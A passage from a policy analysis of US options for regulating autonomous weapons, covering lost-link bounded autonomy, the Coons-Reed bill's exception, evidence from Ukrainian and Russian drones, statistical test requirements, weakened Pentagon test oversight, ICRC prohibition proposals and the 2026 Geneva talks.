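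The table's figures would still apply to the second order. After 20 minutes the tanks could be anywhere in a square more than 13 km wide. But tanks seeking cover probably stop at the first good hiding place, so a commander with a map could approve two or three likely woods and leave out the villages. This would miss some of the tanks but make the risk much lower.

### The exception in the Coons-Reed bill

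Coons and Reed's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* would require people to monitor deployed autonomous weapons consistently and to keep some means of switching them off. A jammed munition cannot meet either requirement, but the bill includes an exception for weapons that no operator continuously monitors. To use it, the secretary of defense must complete the bill's review of the weapon, determine that the weapon is safer and more reliable for its intended use than supervised alternatives that have passed the same review, and then notify the congressional defense committees of that use. The exception applies if no committee objects within 30 days.

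The standard in the sponsors' summary is rough parity with crewed systems. The bill's text instead requires the weapon to be better than the alternatives, but those alternatives are supervised weapons, which could be other drones.

The bill doesn't define "safer," so the secretary could count errors per launch or per target destroyed, whichever supported the decision. An autonomous weapon could hardly be safer per launch than a supervised drone that turns back when the link fails, but it might easily be safer per target destroyed. There may also be no supervised weapon that has passed review for use under heavy jamming, which would leave nothing to compare the autonomous weapon with. Congress could solve both problems by requiring a trial of the two weapons under the same jamming, with errors reported per launch and per target destroyed.

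The exception is also broader than it needs to be. An exempt weapon would not be subject to the bill's policy, general duties or review requirements, including the rule that each approval expires after three years. It would also be exempt from the bill's detailed testing rules, which cover only systems under that policy. The ban on lethal force without appropriate levels of human judgment would still apply. But on a literal reading of the bill, the weapons that nobody can monitor would face the fewest checks after approval. The drafters could instead exempt them only from the requirements a jammed weapon cannot meet, which are those for monitoring and shutdown.

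The committees' power to object may be legally weak. In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let one house of Congress cancel an executive decision, and a president could argue that a single committee has even less authority to do so. The 30-day delay would be modest for a new weapon but long for software that changes weekly. The bill doesn't make clear whether each update to an exempt weapon would need a new notice.

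### Hit rates with onboard guidance

The most cited evidence that autonomy defeats jamming comes from interviews with Ukrainian soldiers and manufacturers. CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (March 2025) reports that onboard guidance raised the success rate of strikes from 10–20 percent to 70–80 percent. Even highly skilled pilots usually achieved only 30–50 percent without it. Units that had needed eight or nine drones to destroy a target could often do so with one or two.

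These figures do not measure bounded autonomy. The guidance takes over once the drone is within visual range and an operator has confirmed the target, so the Pentagon would class the weapon as semi-autonomous. A lost-link rule would also allow this weapon. The figures come from people who use or sell the systems, not from controlled trials. A "hit" can mean landing within a reasonable radius of the target.

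Ukraine ran a more controlled test in September 2026. Each drone had to fly 2 km, find a moving light armored vehicle from at least 500 m away, and hit it while the pilot's hands were off the controls. According to RBC-Ukraine's *Дрон сам находит и уничтожает цель* (2026), each company had up to three attempts and needed two hits to pass. Six of the seven companies passed and received recommendations for purchase. Defense Daily's *Ukrainian AI-Enabled Drone Strikes Have Jumped 10-Fold This Year, MoD Says* reports the defense ministry's statement that AI-guided strikes had increased tenfold during the year.

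The pass mark was low, since a system that hits half the time would pass such a test half the time. Neither account mentions civilian vehicles or decoys on the course, so the trial showed that the drones could hit a vehicle but not that they would avoid hitting the wrong one.

### The V2U and the strike in Zaporizhzhia

Russia provides the evidence closest to real bounded autonomy, although outsiders know little about what bounds it sets. Bondar concludes that Russia has "likely" fielded a fully autonomous drone, the V2U, which carries up to 3 kg of explosive over 40–60 km. Drones that Ukraine recovered in June and July 2025 had mobile-network modems. Those recovered in October and November had no communication equipment, so there was no control signal to jam.

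In one case reported from May 2025, seven V2U drones left their planned mission after detecting a gathering of vehicles and civilians, circled, and then attacked together. Bondar treats this as evidence that the group selected its target autonomously. It may be, but it happened before the earliest recoveries she describes, when V2Us still carried modems, so an operator could have played a part. If the drones did act alone, either nobody had given them firm limits on area and target or the limits did not hold.

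The July 2026 strike in Zaporizhzhia is better documented. The drone was a Molniya, a cheap mass-produced model that Russia originally built to attack targets an operator had locked onto. Russia is thought to have begun testing a self-targeting version in May, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine*, which summarizes a New York Times investigation. The drone flew in a group of about half a dozen that emitted no radio traffic. The onboard computers from this attack and from intact test drones were unencrypted, so Ukrainian investigators could read the terrain images and the code listing the types of object the drones should attack.

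The drone had apparently selected propane tanks as its target, but it failed to clear an apartment building, hit a wall and exploded near people sheltering below. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) reports that it killed a 19-year-old student and two men in their forties.

If the Ukrainian account is right, the recognition software may have worked as its makers intended. The deaths came from poor navigation near buildings, which the area formula omits, and from the decision to send the drone to a gas station. A rule limiting attacks to equipment would not have helped, since a propane tank is equipment. Preventing the deaths would have required a target list limited to military equipment and an order that kept the flight path away from homes.

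Ukraine has also used such weapons. Tom's Hardware reports that Ukrainian quadcopters killed Russian soldiers in autonomous mode as early as 2024, and that Mykhailo Fedorov, who had recently been removed as defense minister, described recent tests against fuel storage and military equipment in Crimea. These reports appear to conflict with CSIS's 2025 finding that Ukraine left engagement decisions to people, although a few experiments would not amount to general practice.

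Older precedents provide less evidence. Israel's radar-hunting Harpy shows that a narrow target type can make autonomy workable, because few civilian objects transmit like a military air-defense radar. But its nine-hour flight time would be much too long for a weapon that hunts vehicles. According to a 2021 report to the UN Security Council, Turkish-made Kargu-2 drones in Libya attacked convoys and retreating fighters without a data link to an operator. Some analysts called the drones fully autonomous, but the manufacturer disputes this, so the case is weak evidence either way.

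### Objections and replies

According to Outlook India, the International Committee of the Red Cross objects that the person who activates an autonomous weapon may not know which object it will strike or when, and that the scene may change before the strike. Supporters can reply that artillery crews also fire into areas they cannot see, and that limiting the weapon to a small square for a short time gives the commander close to the level of knowledge the law already accepts. This reply is convincing for a 2 km square of open ground that a scout saw three minutes ago, but much weaker for the 5 km square in the example order, where one search in 10 might end in a wrongful attack if the illustrative figures were right. The comparison with artillery is also imperfect because gunners choose where to aim each shell, while the munition selects its own target within the square.

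Some critics doubt that militaries need bounded autonomy, and CSIS's findings give them support. Many Russian jammers protect only the area within 200–300 m of a valuable target, while Ukrainian drones lock onto targets from about 1 km on average. An operator can therefore choose the target before the drone enters the jammed area, and the drone can then finish the attack without contact. But Russia also uses powerful long-range jammers, and hills or buildings can block the signal anywhere.

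The need is also a good deal narrower than supporters tend to suggest, since it doesn't extend to every target in a jammed area. If planners know exactly where a target is, they can select it before launch. If it moves quickly and the last sighting is old, the search area becomes too large to be safe. Bounded autonomy helps most with targets that move little and whose rough position is known, such as a mobile radar that switches on for a few minutes at a time. The need to strike such targets is real, especially for weapons with a range of hundreds of kilometers.

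A third worry is that the limits will loosen over time. When munitions return or crash without finding a target, commanders will want larger search squares and longer target lists, and doubling the side of a square quadruples the expected errors. The Molniya suggests this worry is reasonable, since Russia moved it from operator-selected targets to self-targeting tests about two years after it first appeared in combat. The best protection is to set maximum limits in the weapon's senior approval and lock them into its software, so that field commanders can tighten them but not loosen them. Senior officials could still raise the maximums, but they would have to do it on the record.

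Military analyst Oleksii Hetman told UNN that AI in drones compares images with stored examples and does not understand a situation as an operator does. This is a good argument against using it where the lawfulness of an attack depends on context. But the AI should be compared with an operator who has only the information available at the time, and under jamming that operator may see very little.

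### What the evidence shows on the five criteria

Onboard guidance clearly increases **missions completed under jamming** when an operator has already confirmed the target. No public success rate exists for weapons that select their own targets after losing contact, so a comparison should not use the Ukrainian figure of 70–80 percent for them. The gain is probably largest against radars and smallest against vehicles that keep moving.

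Public sources give no rate of **unintended engagements** either. The illustrative calculation gives 16 per 1,000 searches for the 2 km square and 100 for the 5 km square. The criterion is per 1,000 launches, so a staff would have to scale these figures down if only some launches ended in a search without a link. The Zaporizhzhia and V2U cases show that navigation faults and badly chosen target lists matter as well as recognition, but they involve a military with different rules and can't be used to estimate an American error rate.

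For **accountability**, a signed order that states the limits is a better record than general approval of a class of strikes, but a less direct one than an operator's choice of a single target. Investigators in Zaporizhzhia learned a lot because the drone's computers were unencrypted. Ukraine encrypts its drone software to stop Russia from copying it, and the Pentagon would presumably do the same, so it would have to keep readable copies of the software for investigators.

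Hardware should not be the main limit on **time to field**. Versions of the small Nvidia computer found in the Russian drones start at $249, and fitting one Ukrainian targeting kit to a new type of drone takes several weeks to a month. Testing and senior review, which any weapon with a self-targeting mode needs, would take longer. Under the Coons-Reed exception, the notice to Congress would add at least 30 days.

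The effect on **cost** depends on how often the link fails before anyone has selected a target. The drop CSIS reports, from eight or nine drones per target to one or two, comes from terminal guidance, which forces could use without bounded autonomy. Any further saving would come from munitions that would otherwise turn back or crash. The Pentagon would also have to pay for scouts to keep the information fresh, staff to prepare the maps and orders, and tests with enough civilian objects that resemble targets to measure a small error rate.

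## Requiring stronger testing before and after fielding

The 2 percent error rate in the search-area calculation was invented. For a real munition, that figure has to come from tests, and so does any confidence that the munition will stay inside its square and break off when it should. Directive 3000.09 already requires rigorous testing of every autonomous weapon. A stronger rule could set numerical standards, require new tests after software updates, or let an independent official block a weapon that fails. Congress could add these measures to a policy that allows bounded autonomy, and most of them would also make sense under a policy that forbids it.

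### What the tests have to show

Testing an ordinary missile mostly means checking that it hits what the crew aimed at. A weapon that selects its own targets must also avoid attacking anything else, and evaluators cannot test that on a range with a single tank. They need to add tractors, ambulances and friendly vehicles, then count the attacks the weapon should not have made. They also need to feed it false satellite signals to see whether it leaves its area, cut its communications link at different points in the flight, and place heated dummies near the target to see whether it aborts.

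These conditions are hard to stage. Strong jamming can disrupt aircraft navigation and phone networks outside the test range, so American testers can jam only at certain times and places. They can copy the decoys they know about, but an enemy designs new ones after watching what the weapon attacks. Software updates also complicate testing, because a company that retrains its software to ignore inflatable radars may accidentally make it worse at spotting real ones in snow. The Pentagon concedes in *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems* that comprehensive testing has become challenging for many AI components and that the tools for it are still emerging.

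Commanders need test results as much as the officials who approve the weapon do. Owen Daniels, an analyst at Georgetown University, argues in Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026) that people can exercise judgment over military AI only if development, testing and training have taught them where it stops working. A battalion commander who signs an order to use a munition in a 5 km square has little basis for judging the risk if nobody has measured how the munition performs in fog.

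### The rules now in force

Whichever purchasing route a program takes, Section 3 of the Department of Defense directive requires developmental testing, in which engineers check the design, and operational testing, in which troops use the weapon under realistic conditions. Testers must look for unexpected behavior, attack the software as a hacker would, and confirm that engineers can quickly reprogram the algorithms with new data.

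The duty continues after the first operational tests. The Pentagon's independent test office, the Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), tells the weapon's owners which data to collect and how to test later changes. The directive describes a weapon's behavior as a set of operating states and a matrix showing which state can lead to which. The imagined munition might have states for flying under an operator's control, searching alone, attacking, and crashing in an empty field. If an update let it search a second square after finding nothing in the first, testers would have to examine the new state. DOT&E would decide whether the whole weapon needed retesting.

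The directive requires tests to provide "sufficient confidence," and the under secretary for research and engineering oversees the setting of minimum thresholds for risk and reliability. It gives no numbers for the required confidence or the thresholds.

It also requires developers to follow Military Standard 882E, the Pentagon's 2012 standard for system safety. That standard sorts software into five control categories according to how much stands between a software error and an accident:

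| Category | What the software can do | Example in the imagined munition |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Autonomous | Control dangerous hardware with no chance for anyone to intervene safely | Searching and attacking after the link fails |
| 2. Semi-autonomous | Control dangerous hardware, but with time for an independent safeguard to act | Attacking while an operator watches and can abort |
| 3. Redundant fault tolerant | Issue a command that a person or another system must complete | Proposing a strike that the operator must approve |
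| 4. Influential | Supply safety information that helps an operator decide | Showing recent sightings on a map |
| 5. No safety impact | Nothing that affects safety | Keeping a maintenance log |

Engineers combine the category with the worst likely harm to decide how much analysis and testing the software needs. If a failure could kill, category 1 software requires analysis of the requirements, architecture, design and code, followed by in-depth safety testing, while category 3 software requires all of this except the code analysis. The munition moves from category 3 to category 1 when a jammer cuts its link, so engineers would have to build it to the category 1 standard from the start.

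The standard and the directive use the same words differently, which can cause confusion. A fire-and-forget missile is semi-autonomous under the directive because a person chose its target, but its guidance software could be in category 1 under the standard because nobody can stop the missile after launch.

The standard also prescribes a level of effort rather than an acceptable error rate. That made sense for conventional software, because its chance of failure is hard to estimate but engineers can read its code. But a modern recognition program depends on millions of learned numbers that nobody can check line by line, so most of the evidence about it has to come from trials.

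The Department of Defense's *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024), a manual that took effect in December 2024, sets procedures for operational trials and covers AI-enabled and autonomous systems. The test director issued it partly under the authority of Directive 3000.09. The guidance for developmental testers is not binding. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) came out in February 2025, and the Department of Defense (2025) finished a second guidebook, on autonomous systems, in September.

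### How many trials a claim needs

If a weapon behaves correctly with probability R in each trial, its chance of getting through n trials without a failure is Rⁿ. Evaluators want enough trials that a substandard weapon would be very unlikely to manage a clean run. For a confidence level C, they need

Rⁿ ≤ 1 − C, and therefore n ≥ ln(1 − C) / ln(R)

At 95 percent confidence and 99 percent reliability, this is ln(0.05) / ln(0.99), which rounds up to 299 trials. If the weapon fails once, evaluators have to use the chance of one failure or none, which is Rⁿ + n(1 − R)Rⁿ⁻¹, and the requirement grows by more than half:

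| Reliability to show | Trials with no failure | Trials with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 59 | 93 |
| 99% | 299 | 473 |
| 99.9% | 2,995 | 4,742 |

As a rough guide, n trials without a failure rule out failure rates above 3 in n with about 95% confidence. A weapon that fails on 3% of flights would still complete 100 flights without a failure about 5% of the time.

The same formula applies to the misclassification rate in the search-area calculation. Showing that the software mistakes no more than 2 percent of civilian lookalikes for targets takes 149 encounters without an error, and showing no more than 0.5 percent takes 598. Only encounters with lookalikes count, so a flight over an empty field adds none, while one flight past 10 different tractors might add 10.

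The formula limits the chance of passing a bad weapon, but a short test can also reject a good one. A munition with a true reliability of 99.9 percent has about a 74 percent chance of completing 299 trials without a failure. If the rule allows one failure in 473 trials, the munition's chance of passing rises to 92 percent. Developers of good weapons should therefore prefer the longer test.

Evaluators must choose the passing rule before they start, though. Suppose they plan 299 trials with no failures allowed, see one failure, and then extend the test to 473 trials, passing the weapon if it doesn't fail again. A weapon that is only 99 percent reliable now has two ways to pass, so the real confidence falls from 95 percent to about 92 percent.

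All of this assumes that the trials resemble combat and that one result doesn't affect the next. Three hundred flights over the same field on clear mornings are closer to one trial repeated 300 times than to 300 independent trials. Three kinds of terrain, three kinds of weather, three levels of jamming, and decoys either present or absent make 54 combinations, and 299 trials of each would take 16,146 flights. Testers usually spread a smaller number across the combinations, which gives a fair average but can hide a weak spot. If a munition fails one time in ten over snow in fog with heavy jamming and decoys, and only five or six of the 299 flights cover that combination, the tests will more likely than not miss the problem.

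### When the software or the enemy changes

Trial results apply to one version of the software against one set of enemy tactics. Strictly, testers would have to start over when either changes. A company that updated its munition every week and repeated 299 live trials each time would need 15,548 flights a year. At 20 flights a day, each round would take 15 days, so the next two updates would be ready before the company finished testing the first.

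No army would repeat every test after each software update, so testers must decide how much of the old evidence still holds. Engineers can make this easier by keeping the limits on area, time and number of attacks in a small separate program that updates to the recognition software cannot alter. Testers then need to repeat only the recognition trials. They can also replay footage from every earlier flight through the new version and look closely at the scenes where it disagrees with the old one. This is a quick and cheap way to find abilities the new version has lost, but it cannot test the new version on anything the earlier flights did not film.

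An enemy can make earlier test results unreliable even without an update to the weapon. If recognition worked 99 percent of the time against bare tanks, that figure no longer applies once crews start welding cages over their turrets. The directive expects the weapon's owners to monitor for changes in the operational environment, but a munition that hits the wrong object behind enemy lines gives them little information about such changes.

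### What simulation can and cannot replace

Simulation lets testers run thousands of trials cheaply. They can simulate a munition flying past a school bus in many kinds of light, which would be too dangerous to try with a live warhead. The results can also help them decide which conditions to test in their limited number of live flights. Simulation also works well for comparing two versions of the same software.

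Simulation cannot reveal effects that its designers left out. If the simulated snow lacks the glare of real snow, every run will repeat that error. The risk is greater when a company trains its recognition software on images from the same simulator that testers later use to evaluate it, because the software will have learned the simulator's quirks. DOT&E accepts digital models as a way to start testing earlier but insists that testers validate them with live data.

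The formula also gives the number of live missions needed to validate a simulator. If a simulator correctly predicts the outcomes of all 59 live missions in a test, testers can be 95 percent confident that it is right at least 95 percent of the time. That is useful for choosing between designs, but it cannot support a claim that the weapon behaves correctly 99.9 percent of the time.

In December 2025, the Government Accountability Office (GAO) recommended that Pentagon policy require early involvement of testers, repeated testing, and more use of digital twins, which are virtual copies of a weapon that engineers update with data from the real one. The Pentagon fully agreed with seven of GAO's 13 recommendations. By August 2026 it had carried out none of them, according to a letter to Hegseth from members of the two armed services committees (U.S. Senate, 2026).

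### Proposals in Congress

Kelly's U.S. Senate bill gives testers the most power. The director of the test office would have to certify any weapon that can select and engage targets without human supervision before it entered service. At present the director judges test results but has no vote in the senior review. Before certification, an independent team would have to attack the weapon under realistic conditions, including jamming, spoofing and loss of communications. The certificate must also cover retesting after any "significant" software update or change in the operational environment, but the bill does not define "significant". The director would have 18 months to publish testing standards, including benchmarks for reliability. Unless the Pentagon held weapons back until then, the director would be certifying some of them before the standards existed.

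The Coons and Reed bill would require a new review of each weapon every three years, as if the Pentagon had never deployed it. Weapons that officials approved or exempted under the present directive would need new reviews too. A fixed schedule is simple to enforce, but three years is a long time for software that changes weekly. The bill also treats a "substantially similar variant" of an approved weapon as approved. A company could make 50 small updates, each much like the last, and end up with a weapon that behaves quite differently from the one reviewers saw. Comparing each version with the one that passed review, rather than with its immediate predecessor, would close that gap.

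Continuous monitoring can detect changes between those dates. The directive already requires it before fielding, and the bill would too, so the choice is mostly about how to make it work. A unit could record how many munitions it launches and, as far as scouts can see, how many destroy their targets. If trials suggested that 30 in 100 would find a target and only 15 did, the enemy has probably changed something, and the unit should stop using the autonomous mode until testers find out what. This monitoring detects a drop in hits much sooner than a rise in wrongful attacks, because scouts tend to watch the places where they expect targets.

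Kelly's bill would also create an incident repository modeled on aviation. Since the 1970s, American pilots and controllers have reported mistakes and near misses to a system that NASA runs for the Federal Aviation Administration. NASA removes names before sharing the reports, and a pilot who reports promptly can usually avoid a penalty for an unintentional violation. People report more when they don't expect punishment, and near misses are far more common than crashes, so the system can expose a fault before it kills anyone.

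The repository would collect cases in which software selected a target against the commander's intent, even if nobody fired. Those cases could supply error rates from real operations, which no test range can. But a jammed munition leaves no near misses to report, because it either attacks or crashes, and often nobody sees which. The repository would therefore hold the most data on weapons with a working link and the least on those without one, which are the weapons in dispute here. The proposal also leaves open how aviation's confidential reporting would work in the military. NASA does not punish pilots or run airlines, whereas the Pentagon would keep its own repository and discipline its own troops. Reports of suspected violations of the law of war could not remain confidential.

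The Senate committee's draft defense bill combines much of both proposals. The Arms Control Association reports that the bill would make the test office responsible for ensuring that these weapons work in realistic conditions against an enemy that adapts.

### Who would do the testing

That office has lost most of its staff. In May 2025, Hegseth ordered it to cut its authorized civilian posts from 126 to 30 and to end its contractor support within seven days, according to Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). Staffing recovered to 45 by September. The number of programs the office oversees fell from 265 to 173, though some left the list because they had finished testing or the Pentagon had canceled them.

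GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) found that the reorganization streamlined some processes but left the remaining staff with more work than they could handle, sometimes in fields they did not know. They also lost access to test data for about two months. Staff pointed in particular to gaps in electronic warfare expertise, which evaluators need to judge a weapon under jamming. Kelly's bill would have this office certify weapons under those conditions. GAO identified no weapon that reached troops with a fault because of the cuts. Some of its evidence comes from staff who had just lost colleagues, but the mismatch between the office's task and its workforce doesn't depend on their opinions.

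Small drones may get no oversight from the office. As of February 2026, it oversaw 15 of the roughly 110 programs on the Pentagon's main fast track for purchasing. Section 3 of the directive still applies to the rest, but the office approves test plans only for major programs and those it chooses to oversee, so a service could buy a loitering munition and judge the test results largely on its own. GAO has suggested that Congress consider whether to require some form of oversight for these programs.

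The fiscal 2026 defense authorization law already requires the Pentagon to request enough money for its weapons testing office to do its job, but the Pentagon's fiscal 2027 request would cut the office's budget by two-thirds. The Pentagon expects the reorganization to save more than $300 million a year, about half a percent of its request for drones. Critics say the cuts could lead to costly mistakes, according to *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (Terrill, 2026). By the end of July, the office's unclassified annual reports had disappeared from its website, so outsiders now have even less information to judge by.

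The Pentagon's AI office has similar problems. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published on October 14, 2026, counted 378 AI uses across the department. The office's responsible AI division, which is supposed to support testing and monitoring, is understaffed. Military Times reports that 29 of the 64 tasks in the department's 2022 plan for responsible AI were still incomplete in April. The council where the services share their problems did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025.

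GAO surveyed ten projects, including software that identifies targets. Officials on three of them did not know whether their systems would be monitored after deployment. Most teams had taken at least initial steps toward the Pentagon's principles, but the GAO director who led the review told NPR that those principles come from a memo, not a binding instruction. That may be the best argument for putting testing rules into law, though a law would probably change little without staff to apply it. The Pentagon agreed to address the staffing problem but had not done so by October 22.

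### Whether testing costs lives

Hegseth made the case against more testing in November 2025: "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." Soldiers have to do without a weapon while it is being tested, as they do when approvals are slow, and an imperfect munition may still be much better than an artillery barrage or an infantry assault on the same target.

The argument is sound but incomplete, because its conclusion depends on how likely the tests are to find a serious fault. Suppose, with invented figures, that a munition would save five soldiers a month and that proper testing would delay it by four months, so 20 soldiers would die whom it would have saved. Suppose also that a hidden fault would kill three civilians a month for two years, or 72 in total. Testing then saves lives on balance if the chance of finding and fixing such a fault is above about 28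 percent. That chance is probably far lower for a small change to a proven weapon, but it might well be higher for a new weapon that selects its own targets. This calculation counts the lives of American soldiers and foreign civilians equally and assumes that nobody would notice the fault for two years, and a decision-maker could dispute either assumption.

The lawmakers who wrote to Hegseth noted that Congress created the test office in 1983 after scandals that included M16 rifles malfunctioning in Vietnam. Those malfunctions harmed the American troops who used the rifles, so weak testing can also raise the operational risk that Hegseth wants to reduce.

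Testing may not be the main cause of delay either. MeriTalk's *GAO: DOD Weapons Acquisition Continues to Face Delays* summarizes a July 2026 assessment in which major programs took more than 12 years on average to deliver anything. Immature technology and staff shortages were prominent causes. But Wood and Hamilton's complaint that testing can take longer than a software version stays in use probably applies to a drone company that rewrites its software in days. The December 2025 review concluded that better testing practices could make purchasing faster, according to MeriTalk's *GAO Flags Gaps in DOD Testing Policies*.

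Some testing rules seem needlessly slow for drones. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, recommends adapting safety rules for tests to uncrewed systems, because a crash with nobody aboard puts fewer lives at risk. A service could also field a weapon in stages. After 299 trials without a failure against radars in open country, it could approve only that use, then add vehicle targets or built-up areas if further trials supported those uses. Some units would get the weapon early, but only for uses the trials had covered.

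### How testing affects the five criteria

Better testing should raise the number of missions completed under jamming if it exposes navigation and guidance faults while engineers can still fix them. Slow retesting would lower that number, because units would have to fly old software against new decoys. Nobody has published figures for either effect.

The likely benefit is larger for unintended engagements. If 299 realistic test launches produced none, that would rule out a rate above 10 per 1,000 at 95 percent confidence. Ruling out a rate above 1 per 1,000 would take 2,995 launches without one. No other policy produces a measurement like this before the weapon enters combat. But tests cannot stop a commander from sending a reliable weapon to the wrong place, as Russian operators apparently did in Zaporizhzhia.

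Test records would aid accountability by showing investigators whether developers had already seen a weapon behave the same way, and Kelly's certificate would name the one official who decided to trust it. Government investigators could use classified records but the public could not, and the removal of the annual reports makes that difference more important.

The delay to fielding depends heavily on the test standard. At 20 flights a day, 299 trials take about 15 days and 2,995 take about 150, not counting any wait for a range with jamming equipment or for a qualified evaluator. At present staffing, that wait could easily be longer than the flying. If each update needed new live trials, the requirement would slow updates more than new weapons.

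Testing costs the most if every trial destroys a munition. At a hypothetical price of $100,000 per munition, 299 trials would cost about $30 million and 2,995 about $300 million. Recognition trials can be done for a small fraction of that with reusable drones, or with the munition's camera and computer mounted under a light aircraft. Ranges, jammers, target vehicles and evaluators would cost money every year, but several weapons programs could share them.

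## Prohibiting some autonomous weapons outright

A prohibition rules out a kind of weapon or use in advance, however well the weapon performs in trials, whereas a testing rule lets the Pentagon field any weapon that passes. Directive 3000.09 contains no outright prohibition. As Human Rights Watch notes in its review of the 2023 text, officials may approve even an autonomous weapon that targets people.

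### How a ban differs from a rule on each engagement

A lost-link rule controls what a drone does when its connection fails, so the same drone can be legal in one attack and illegal in the next. A ban on developing a class of weapon applies much earlier, before engineers can start work. A ban only on use would let the Pentagon build the weapon and store it in case an enemy used one first.

A ban also rules out acceptable attacks, so a commander who could show that an attack on enemy infantry would harm no civilians would still have to forgo it. The directive instead allows attacks and accepts that some failures will occur. But a ban spares officials from arguing over each weapon under wartime pressure, when the argument for an exception looks strongest.

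Congress could also make a ban broader than any Pentagon policy. The directive does not bind the Central Intelligence Agency, which has flown armed drones, or border and police agencies. It also permits foreign sales, after which the United States no longer has exclusive control of the weapons.

### The Red Cross proposal

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) would prohibit two kinds of autonomous weapon and regulate the rest. ICRC official Cordula Droege said, "It's not about banning all autonomous weapon systems," according to The News International's *AI weapons could soon be impossible to control, Red Cross warns*.

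The first prohibition covers weapons that target people. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) would forbid developing or using any autonomous weapon "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons." It would also forbid weapons whose target profile (the sensor readings the weapon treats as a target) represents a person in some other way. The quoted wording closely follows the definition of an antipersonnel mine in the 1997 Mine Ban Treaty.

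The ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which using autonomous weapons against people would not seriously risk breaking the law. Wounded or surrendering soldiers have legal protection, but on camera they may look much like soldiers who are still fighting. The ICRC also warns that if armies develop these weapons, police forces, armed groups and criminals could use them too.

The search-area formula from the discussion of bounded autonomy gives another reason to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people. Civilians are usually far more common than tractors that look like tanks. Suppose 10 civilians are outdoors in each square kilometer, and the software mistakes only 0.1 percent of them for fighters. A search of a 2 km by 2 km square then produces 10 × 4 × 0.001 = 0.04 expected wrongful engagements. The vehicle example gave 0.016 for the same square, even though its software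 made mistakes 20 times as often. The argument is weaker for a trench line that civilians left long ago, but the weapon could still attack soldiers who are surrendering there.

The second prohibition covers weapons when the user cannot anticipate and limit their effects in an attack as the law of war requires. It mostly applies existing law against indiscriminate attacks. Whether a weapon breaks the rule depends heavily on the area and time in which its orders allow it to operate, so the rule works better as a ban on certain uses than on a class of hardware. The clearest exception would be a weapon that kept retraining itself after approval, because its behavior could drift from anything testers had measured.

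The ICRC would limit the remaining autonomous weapons to targets that are "military objectives by nature," such as tanks, missiles, military radars and warships. Other things become lawful targets only through their use, purpose or location, which can change. The ICRC's example is a civilian bus that carries troops and then goes back to carrying passengers before the weapon strikes. The ICRC also wants human judgment and control, and testing under realistic and varied conditions.

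The imagined munition that hunts radars and armored vehicles would probably be legal under these rules if its search area were small enough. A tank has people in it, but the target profile describes the vehicle. Trucks are a harder case, since a civilian truck carrying shells is a military objective only because of how it is being used. If the Ukrainian account of the Zaporizhzhia strike is right, the drone broke the rule that targets must be military by nature, since a gas station's propane tanks are not.

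### AI and nuclear launch

The Senate committee's draft defense bill, which Congress has not yet passed, contains one categorical ban. According to the Arms Control Association, it would forbid the use of AI and autonomy for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon." Members of both parties sought such a ban in 2023. Unlike Gillibrand's bill, the draft does not ban using AI for nuclear targeting. That omission matters because software can influence a launch decision without making it, for example by wrongly reporting incoming missiles or proposing the targets.

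Lost communications are the main reason anyone would consider automating a launch. During the Cold War, the Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter to pass on launch orders if an attack killed the country's leaders. By most accounts, a small crew in a bunker still had to act before any missile could launch.

In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The Chinese government's summary of the meeting included the same point, according to *Mỹ và Trung Quốc tuyên bố nhất trí* in the Vietnamese newspaper Báo Gia Lai. They agreed fairly easily because neither side had said it wanted a machine to make this decision. Banning machines from making it would not change how loitering munitions operate, so Congress could add the ban to any of the other policies.

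### What governments agreed in Geneva

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons already has protocols on mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers, as Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains, and many governments want another on autonomous weapons. On September 4, 2026, the convention's expert group agreed on a set of elements for a possible instrument. Italy's Foreign Ministry (2026) called the agreement a positive signal at a time of deep geopolitical divisions.

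According to a United Nations transcript, the group's chair said the agreed definition depends on what a system can do, whatever its designers intended. The Pentagon's semi-autonomous category depends on what a weapon is "intended" to do, so a drone like the Altius could be semi-autonomous under the Pentagon's definition and autonomous under the agreed one. The two definitions are closer on groups of targets. The chair said a weapon selects targets autonomously when it makes its own choice within a class of targets, but not when personnel have identified the formation themselves. That distinction is also the stronger reading of the HALO Act's lost-link rule.

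The final text was weaker than earlier drafts. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) attributes this to objections from Russia, the United States and other states, which led to the removal of references to design, development, predictability and reliability. The chair had already dropped a paragraph because some delegations rejected the word "shall" as treaty language. Austria regretted this because the paragraph covered manufacturing, among other things, according to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). The text still affirms that complying with the law requires human control and judgment.

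The review conference that followed ended early on November 21. It gave the expert group two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether the instrument should be binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). Before the meeting, the United States had proposed five years of talks toward a non-binding agreement, while the conference chair had proposed two years to negotiate a binding protocol. Britain, France and Germany wanted to leave the legal status open, according to The Straits Times' *US and Russia to oppose talks on limiting autonomous weapons* (2026). The outcome is closest to their position.

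Support for negotiations is broad, but the counts measure different things. In September, 76 states, including 70 of the convention's 128 members, backed moving to negotiations on binding rules. In October, 163 states supported a UN General Assembly committee resolution calling for an instrument. But the convention works by consensus, so a single member can block a protocol, as Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* notes. A Secretary of War writing rules for 2027 to 2031 should therefore not count on a treaty from this forum before 2028, if one comes at all.

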